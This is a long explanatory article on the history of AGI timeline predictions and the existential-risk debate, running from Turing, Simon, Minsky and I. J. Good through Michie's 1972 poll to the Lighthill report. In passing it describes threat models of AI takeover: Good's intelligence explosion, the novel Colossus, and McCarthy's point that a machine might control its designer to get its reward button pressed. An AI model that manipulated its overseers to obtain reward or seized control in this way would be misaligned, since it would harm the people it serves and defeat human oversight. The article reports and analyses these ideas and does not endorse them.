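# AI existential risk and the record of AGI predictions

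## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Computer scientists have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Another kind of prediction is that superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans in practically every field, could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers call a danger of that size an existential risk.

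Critics usually argue that AGI has been twenty years away since the 1950s, so nobody needs to take warnings about superintelligence seriously. OnlySky's *Our AI future* makes the full argument. It cites failed forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s, then the household robots and driverless cars that did not arrive on time. The column compares believers in a coming machine takeover with Christians who have announced the return of Jesus for centuries, and it puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says that superintelligence is near.

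The predicted interval varies with the speaker. In Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, written early in 2025, it has shrunk to a handful of years. The article argues that this is convenient because the date is near enough to tempt an audience but far enough off that most people will have forgotten the promise by then. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes AI in a longer list of things that many people expected to end civilisation, alongside nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion and global warming. It grants, however, that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs to be assessed separately from the pattern.

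### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint combines three claims:

(a) The dates that forecasters gave in the past were wrong.

(b) The dates that forecasters give now are therefore unreliable.

(c) The case for existential risk depends on those dates.

Each can be true while the next is false.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of the language-model approach to AI, cites past errors as a reason for doubt today. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told his audience that human-like intelligence is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because for 70 years it always has been. This induction from errors that all point the same way deserves some weight. But every date that expires before AGI arrives is a miss, so a list of expired dates would contain only misses whether AGI were a day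 away or two centuries away. Telling those situations apart requires examining either the pattern of the errors, which researchers tested statistically between 2012 and 2016, or the evidence behind the newer dates.

Even people who take forecasting seriously have mixed views of that evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the inputs have predictive value, including trends in computing power and the regular improvement of models with scale. They also concede that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check its calibration against. A new date could therefore be right even if all the old ones were wrong, but nobody can yet use a track record to show that the new dates are reliable.

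People can also distrust current AGI dates without knowing anything about the 1960s. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard AI executives' predictions as marketing, and these predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects timelines of two to three years, mainly because language models in the summer of 2025 did badly at tasks ranging from telling the time to planning. Newer systems may have improved at some of these tasks, but his argument is still about what machines can do and does not depend on the record of earlier forecasts.

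Calling AGI predictions unreliable proves less than it may seem to, because an unreliable date can be too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for human-level performance moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. A sceptic can fairly say that an estimate that shifts by thirteen years in one year is not worth much. But the shift was towards the present, so anyone reassured by the older date would have had less reason for reassurance a year later.

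Several sceptics about the predicted dates reject the claim that the case for existential risk depends on them. An analysis from the think tank Brookings denies that AI firms are close to a system that could threaten humanity, but says that laboratories aiming at general intelligence must eventually face the existential risk. Marcus wants much more work on safety and remarks that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". Critics can also object to the case for existential risk on grounds that do not depend on when AGI arrives. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence is not a quantity on which one can rank machines against people, that self-improvement levels off like almost every other process, and that AI systems will not spontaneously develop goals of their own.

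Some warnings include a date. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the probability above 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied partly on timing, since he does not think today's machines are superintelligent. He also objected that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from its motive to the death of every human being, which does not depend on a date. Writers on the risk have argued since 2014 over how much of the general case needs one.

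### Forecasts with and without a date

People who consider AI an existential risk argue that developers may build systems that are more capable than humans and whose goals may differ from ours. They add that we may be unable to correct these systems, and so may lose control of our future.

The argument that AI poses an existential risk is close to a conditional forecast. Such a forecast claims that something will happen if someone builds a certain kind of system, but gives no date. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an example. A dated forecast is a claim that something will happen by a stated time. For example, OODA Loop reported in April 2024 that Elon Musk had forecast the arrival of AGI at the end of 2025.

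Yudkowsky and Soares insist that predicting what is coming is different from predicting when. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they decline to name a year and compare themselves with Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard's 1939 letter correctly warned the United States about nuclear weapons, though he could not have known that the first test was six years away. The comparison shows that a person can be right about what is coming without knowing when it will arrive. It does not show that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because people who are wrong about what is coming can also decline to give a date.

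In practice, many forecasts fall between the two kinds. Yudkowsky's research organisation, MIRI, quotes a 2009 conversation in which he called it pretty obvious that within one to ten decades people would build an AI able to improve itself up to superintelligence. That window runs from 2019 to 2109, so most of his listeners will die before the forecast can be proved wrong. Hedged wording can also make a forecast hard to disprove. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", a statement that can remain true even if 2026 ends without AGI.

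Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive a timeline. It may be a single date or a spread of probabilities over many dates. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A survey that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, discussed in 2016 asked AI scientists for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine performance. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. A respondent who gave those answers saw a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2024 and a 10% chance that it would still not have arrived by 2070. A headline saying that experts expect human-level AI in 2050 would leave out this spread. Reaching the end of 2024 without human-level AI did not refute such a forecast, and reaching the end of 2050 without it would not either, since half of the probability lies after that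 year. Showing that the forecaster did badly would require comparing many forecasts with many outcomes, and AGI offers only one outcome.

### Why the definition moves the date

A predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that developers will have such a system by 2030. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and said it was "probably a handful of years away" in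 remarks collected by Axios.

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. The recent large surveys set a strict standard, under which HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that outperformed every office worker but could not repair a burst pipe would not be HLMI, though it might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and could meet DeepMind's, which leaves out physical work. The definition of HLMI has also changed over time, and Sarma and colleagues give an older one, under which HLMI need only carry out most human professions as well as a typical human does.

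Comparing dates from different people mixes up their definitions with their opinions. The 2023 survey of AI researchers allows a cleaner comparison because it covered two targets. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. In one place they attribute it to deployment, since in their reading full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. Elsewhere they list it among the effects of how a question is framed. If deployment explains the gap, the two dates answer different questions and don't conflict. If framing explains it, researchers gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same thing, and we learn rather little about their beliefs from a single median in such a survey.

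Some confusion about AGI dates comes from deployment. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when people use it widely; and when it visibly affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Prediction platforms, where the public bets or votes on future events, tend to give earlier dates because they need concrete criteria to settle a question, and these criteria set a lower bar than the broad idea of AGI does.

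Some critics conclude that the term AGI cannot be usefully defined. Hanna and Bender argue that its definitions vary so widely because vagueness suits the companies trying to build it. According to the OODA Loop report, LeCun said that there is "no such thing as AGI" because human intelligence is itself nowhere near general. He preferred to speak of human-level AI, which he also thought was distant. On his view, a predicted date for AGI cannot be too early or too late, because the term does not refer to anything.

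### The AI effect

Definitions also change after machines reach a milestone. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers treated chess as a central example of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in a passage that Open Philanthropy reproduces, recalled the young AI scientists' faith that finding the essence of great chess playing would mean finding the core of human intellectual behaviour. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but hardly anyone concluded that IBM had built a mind. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) attributes the victory to number-crunching by a machine that IBM had built only to play chess.

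The AI effect is the tendency to treat an ability as a mark of intelligence only until computers have it. The website AI Myths quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." AI researchers sometimes complain that this is moving the goalposts. A more charitable explanation is that people learned from the chess computer Deep Blue that they had been wrong about chess. They had assumed that anything able to play at that level could also do many other things, as a human champion can, but Deep Blue could not.

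Newer cases have the same ambiguity. The writer in Persuasion discounts AI systems' passes in the bar exam, the test American lawyers must take before they practise, because it largely tests recall of the law and lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. That may well be true, but it was equally true when only humans took the exam, and few people then saw it as a reason to doubt the results.

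Old forecasts are hard to score when the standard for machine intelligence changes. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 1960 that machines would show real intelligence by 2000, meaning that they would beat the best humans at chess. By the standard of 1960, the forecast came true three years early, but by the standard of 2000 it failed. Changing the standard afterwards can let critics dismiss a correct forecast or forecasters defend a failed one. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania separates two predictions that people often score as one. He thinks those who said AI would get much better very fast have clearly been correct, but he has yet to see the growth or job losses that would support the prediction that it would transform the world.

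By 2026 some AI executives had begun to announce that AGI had already arrived. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* calls such claims contentious and says they fall short of the more considered definitions of AGI. Others declared that the "singularity" had arrived, a word whose usual meanings include a point at which technology accelerates beyond human control. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of them had defined the word, tries several definitions himself and finds that none has been met.

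Whether Musk was right to predict AGI by the end of 2025 therefore depends on the definition. Under the HLMI definition he was wrong, because machines could not do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under OpenAI's charter, it depends on how much work counts as "most". If the executives who say that AGI is already here are using the word correctly, he was off by a few months at most.

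## 1950 to 1973: the first forecasts and what their authors said

Lists of failed AI forecasts usually begin with Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and sometimes I. J. Good. All four were optimistic about thinking machines, but they gave dates for different things, and Minsky denied making the most extreme forecast attributed to him.

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a computer could think, and replaced the question with a test. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, shorten his forecast to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". His own forecast was more modest. He expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the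 machine correctly after five minutes. A program could meet that standard by fooling three questioners in ten for five minutes, which is far less than doing the full range of human intellectual work, so Turing was not predicting a date for AGI. No program had met the standard by 2000, so his forecast failed.

The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In a proposal written the year before, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon suggested that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves. They gave no year for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal's expectations very wrong, but they find it careful and think that a dispassionate observer in 1955 could have been as confident. Computers already did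 calculations that only highly trained people could do, so researchers had little reason to suspect that abilities people find effortless, such as understanding ordinary English, can be the hardest to program.

There were reasons for doubt even then. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory (73,728 bits). Anyone who expected intelligence from such a computer was assuming that most of the processing in a human brain is unnecessary for intelligence.

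### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped to write some of the first AI programs, gave a talk in 1957 that critics have quoted ever since. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the talk's broad claims from its dated forecasts. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future", to which he attached no year, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also made the narrower forecasts that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The music forecast is harder to score because the answer depends on which critics one asks.

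In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He was discussing which jobs people would still have in 1980, and he expected comparative advantage to decide that. This is the economic principle that two parties gain when each does the work it is relatively best at, even if one of them is better at everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from leaving the typing to him. Simon thought people would keep jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem-solving and face-to-face services.

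Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have been predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence. That seems right under the strict definition in recent surveys, because Simon expected employers to keep preferring people for some tasks. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them, so comparative advantage doesn't weaken Simon's claim about capability. He also distinguished what was technologically possible from what made economic sense. If AGI means being able to do the work, he forecast it for 1980 and was wrong.

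Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He lived until 2016, so he had in effect allowed 55 years, and even after that the word "may" keeps the forecast from being strictly false. He was bolder in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. AI systems could play superb chess by 1997, but the problem was not "substantially solved" on any reasonable reading of the phrase.

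### The *Life* article of 1970

In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. He quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach reported that other researchers thought this timetable was wishful and that many asked for fifteen years.

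According to two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, Minsky denied the quotation in writing at the time. He also called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser gathers other evidence against the article. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach also misspelt Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, but according to Crevier it could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

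These errors make Darrach an unreliable source, but they do not establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky later recalled agreeing with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky taking this view before 1981. By April 1972, McCarthy was estimating a wait of five to five hundred years, though he may have been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

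Minsky's own publications are probably the best guide to his opinion. In 1967 he wrote "within a generation," which is several times longer than the three to eight years quoted in *Life*, and nobody disputes that he wrote it. A fair list of failed forecasts would include the 1967 sentence and leave out the one in *Life*.

### I. J. Good's moving date

Irving John Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, attached a date to an argument that people who worry about existential risk still use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design still better ones, and human intelligence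 would fall far behind. Good called this rapid growth in capability an "intelligence explosion".

The physicist B. V. Bowden had objected on British television that nobody needs a machine only as intelligent as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that a merely average machine would be a waste of money, but replied that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this estimate, and if each further gain in intelligence cost many times more than the last, the growth could slow down before it became an explosion.

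Good attached dates to this idea at least four times in eleven years.

| Year | What Good forecast | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | 14 to 34 |

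The first estimate comes from Good (1959), who guessed in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that building a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. People tend to leave out his condition that the guess applied only if someone succeeded within a hundred years. He thought this was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he put it at 60%. Then even if he was certain of his range, he saw only a 60% chance of a useful artificial brain by 1989.

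He based the guess on a comparison between brains and electronics. The human cortex has billions of neurons, which made early success seem less likely. But electronic parts might soon work a million times as fast as neurons, and engineers could select good designs deliberately, without the waste of blind evolution.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. Engineers could educate the resulting machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a better one. He guessed 1978 for "when all this will come to pass" and put the cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. He also wrote that he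 might be wrong, and that we might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for tasks like finding information.

Good's predicted date hardly moved between 1959, when the midpoint of his guess was 1979, and 1962, when his central date was 1978. Over the next eight years it moved back sixteen years, to 1994. His 1965 forecast, which Muehlhauser quotes, was that arrival by 2000 was more probable than not. It doesn't help to locate the shift, because it is consistent with a median of either 1978 or 1994.

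Good's forecasts do not fit the twenty-year claim. A forecaster who always places AGI twenty years ahead moves the date by one year each year, but Good moved his twice as fast. His central date went from twenty years away to sixteen and then to twenty-four. These distances average exactly twenty years, so the average alone would seem to confirm the claim. He seems to have become more cautious as the years passed without much sign of AGI.

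A change of target might explain part of the movement, since a useful artificial brain sounds easier to build than an ultraintelligent one. But Good did not expect a long gap between them, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the "critical size" for an explosion.

All of these dates have passed, including 2004, the end of the last range. The missed dates show that Good misjudged how hard the engineering would be. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone built a machine that could design its own successors, because nobody had built one by any of his dates. That part of his forecast was conditional on such a machine being built, and he kept it as he moved the date later.

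### Warnings with and without dates

Good warned about the intelligence explosion from the start. In his 1959 lecture, he said it might lead to Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He expected only a short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many. So he valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

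In 1962 Good worried that rival machines might come into conflict, and suggested that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. He was optimistic about the Cold War, and supposed that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a history of ideas about AI risk, is less optimistic. In Muehlhauser's summary, the superpowers race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

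Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people had to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of a machine he expected within a few decades.

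Others gave warnings without a timetable. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control "at some stage". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in 1960 that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Even Good's warnings concern what an ultraintelligent machine might do whenever it arrives, though his dates presumably made them seem more urgent.

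### The sceptics and Dreyfus

Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, was calmer about machines taking over. In 1963 he wrote that this bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all". He expected remarkable advances in some kinds of programming within ten or twenty years. But in 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job, a description that fits today's neural networks fairly well.

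At the panel discussion where Shannon made this suggestion, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted he was not an expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. (A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704, according to Muehlhauser.) Minsky also offered bets on how well the computer would eventually read letters and handwriting. Pierce was not persuaded and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

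J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was vaguer about dates than either side. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That would leave perhaps fifteen years for people and computers to work closely together, but Licklider wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made the most thorough criticism in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Most AI programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. A chess program, for example, searched through possible moves and scored the positions they led to. Dreyfus accepted that such programs had some early successes but predicted they would soon reach their limits.

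Dreyfus's reason was that people don't usually think this way. A chess master sees which part of the board matters and thinks about that, rather than examining thousands of moves. Someone listening to an ambiguous sentence usually hears only the meaning that fits the situation. Dreyfus argued that these skills depend on a background of mostly unconscious experience that nobody can write out as a set of rules. A program without that background has to search through far too many possibilities or rely on a programmer to decide in advance what is relevant.

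AI researchers mostly ignored or ridiculed the argument. Dreyfus had reported that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, and Seymour Papert of MIT arranged for him to play a program called Mac Hack, which beat him. The loss embarrassed Dreyfus but did little to weaken his argument, since he had not claimed that computers would never play chess. Muehlhauser had suspected that the researchers were right to dismiss Dreyfus until he read the 1965 report. He now thinks its criticism of the methods of the 1960s was "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

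That verdict applies only to the methods of the day. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser points out that the rest of the report shows he meant a computer running the symbolic programs of the time. His objection to handwritten rules applies much less to a system that learns from experience. Although Good's date was wrong, he made a decent guess about the technique. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, so Dreyfus's criticism was more of a problem for Simon's forecasts than for Good's.

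Muehlhauser considers whom he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have joined the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knows what happened.

### Michie's poll of 1972

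In June 1972, ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Its organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, gave participants a questionnaire at the start and again at the end. He asked when machines would be roughly as intelligent as adult humans and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate take-over".

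The group discussed losing control of systems too complex to understand, computer aids for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence, but put off doing anything about them. McCarthy considered it "too early to speculate" and thought policy could wait until researchers understood AI well enough to build it, although he also saw a danger in machines that improve themselves in ways no human understands. He observed that a machine built to make its designer press a reward button might do so more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. Powell says the group was disingenuous to plead that it was too early. Its members were willing to speculate about the distant future, and Michie had funding to defend against a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill.

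Michie also put the questions to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in 1973. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected human-level machines in twenty years or less, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. The exact percentages are a little uncertain. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 as percentages, but these add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people, which would make the shares about 29%, 31% and 40%.

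On either count, the famous optimists were in a minority. Simon had predicted AI within twenty years in 1960, and Good's date of 1994 was twenty-two years after the poll. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with six public forecasts from before 1980. All six put AI less than thirty years away, while the poll's median answer was fifty years. Surveys since 2005 have commonly had medians of twenty to forty years, so Michie's respondents were, if anything, less optimistic than later experts.

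Some of the gap probably comes from who chose to publish forecasts. Most early AI papers contained none, and a researcher who thought human-level machines were a century away had little reason to write an article about it. But the poll also came fifteen years after Simon's talk, when researchers had seen many disappointing results, so it doesn't show whether the field agreed with him in 1957.

The answer options were also coarse. Respondents could choose five, ten, twenty, fifty or more than fifty years, apparently with no option between twenty and fifty. Someone who expected to wait thirty-five years had to pick twenty or fifty, so the median answer could be fifty even if the typical respondent expected a much shorter wait. Michie apparently did not ask how confident respondents were, either.

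When AI Impacts published *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet been proved wrong. The deadline for the fifty-year forecasts passed in 2022. The largest group chose more than fifty years, and they were right unless one thinks the AI systems of 2022 had the intelligence of an adult human.

The replies about a takeover were more evenly divided. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Just over a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years. Unless very different people answered the two questions, some of those who took the risk seriously must have thought the machines were more than twenty years away.

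## 1973 to 2011: funding cuts, caution, and the futurists' dates

When Donald Michie published his poll in 1973, AI was losing the confidence of its funders. For most of the next twenty years, researchers rarely gave dates for human-level machines. When dates became common again in the 1990s, many came from a small group of futurists.

### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. McCarthy, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, writes that the council's head, Brian Flowers, wanted help deciding which to support. Flowers asked James Lighthill, a famous specialist in hydrodynamics who said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with replies from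 four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. The first was advanced automation, which meant getting machines to do particular jobs, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a molecule. The second was computer models of the nervous system, which helped biologists and psychologists test their theories. The third was building robots, which he placed between the other two. He also counted chess programs and programs that use language as robot building, because they imitate human abilities without doing a useful job.

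He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in models of the nervous system. He was much harsher about robots, the part of the field that aimed at general intelligence, and wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

Lighthill blamed many of the failures on the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a program has ten options at every step, it must check 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. He concluded that programs worked only when their programmers supplied a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject.

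Lighthill used failed forecasts as part of his evidence. He wrote that inflated predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed the whole field. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him to predict an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these. He did not name the writers, though he did consult I. J. Good, whose central date was then 1994. Lighthill was right to be suspicious, since both dates passed without such a machine.

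His own expectations have a mixed record. He reported that people who had studied the work generally believed no system would learn from a large body of knowledge in a highly general way during the twentieth century, and none did. But he also thought handwriting recognition looked "completely out of reach", and that machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Computers now routinely read handwriting and recognise spoken words from large vocabularies.

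Lighthill also expected AI to break up within 25 years, with automation joining engineering and the models of the nervous system joining biology and psychology. AI instead became a standard part of computer science, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. By 1991 a model curriculum from the main American computing societies included AI and robotics among ten subjects for every student.

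Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied that the research Lighthill called robot-building had a clear aim of its own, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the other two kinds of work could flourish without it. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That is a fair defence of their competence, but they had not solved the problem.

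Optimists could also point to SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd had written at MIT. It answered questions in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table and moved them when asked. Lighthill admired it but doubted that its methods would work for a much larger subject. According to Haigh, Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

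Historians doubt that the review was as independent as it looked. Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, another Communications of the ACM column, that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, which had been pressing for an expensive American computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions evidence from the historian Jon Agar that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about what to find. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Given that principle, Lighthill would probably have disliked block-stacking robots even if nobody had made forecasts about them.

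The report badly damaged AI research in Britain. An introduction to the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in a leading AI textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, that the government based its decision to end support in all but two universities on the report. Other accounts give the number as three. Large-scale funding returned only in the 1980s with the Alvey programme, Britain's response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers.

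### The American cuts and the first AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after AI fails to meet expectations. Many accounts date the first one from about 1974 to 1980 and blame it on both American and British funding cuts.

American AI was vulnerable because it had few funders. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says the field's growth depended largely on public money, and that most federal support came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, later renamed DARPA. In the 1960s ARPA funded MIT and Stanford generously, without making them compete formally or commit to delivering a particular product.

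This money became harder to get. In 1966 an expert committee found that no program could translate general scientific texts and that none was in prospect, and the government then stopped paying for work on machine translation. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to serve a military purpose, although Haigh dates the explicit limit on ARPA to 1973. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth three million dollars a year. The agency had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the researchers had built one that understood words only in a particular order.

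An article in Technology's Stories attributes ARPA's cuts to promises that the pioneers of AI could not keep. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered colleagues caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". He said they had promised DARPA too much at first and felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

The change in the law is an alternative explanation for the funding cuts. It followed concern during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research, and it would have hurt basic AI research even if every program had worked as promised. But it cannot explain the end of translation funding in 1966, which came earlier, and it explains at most part of the decision to cancel the speech contract, since the military wanted what that contract was meant to produce.

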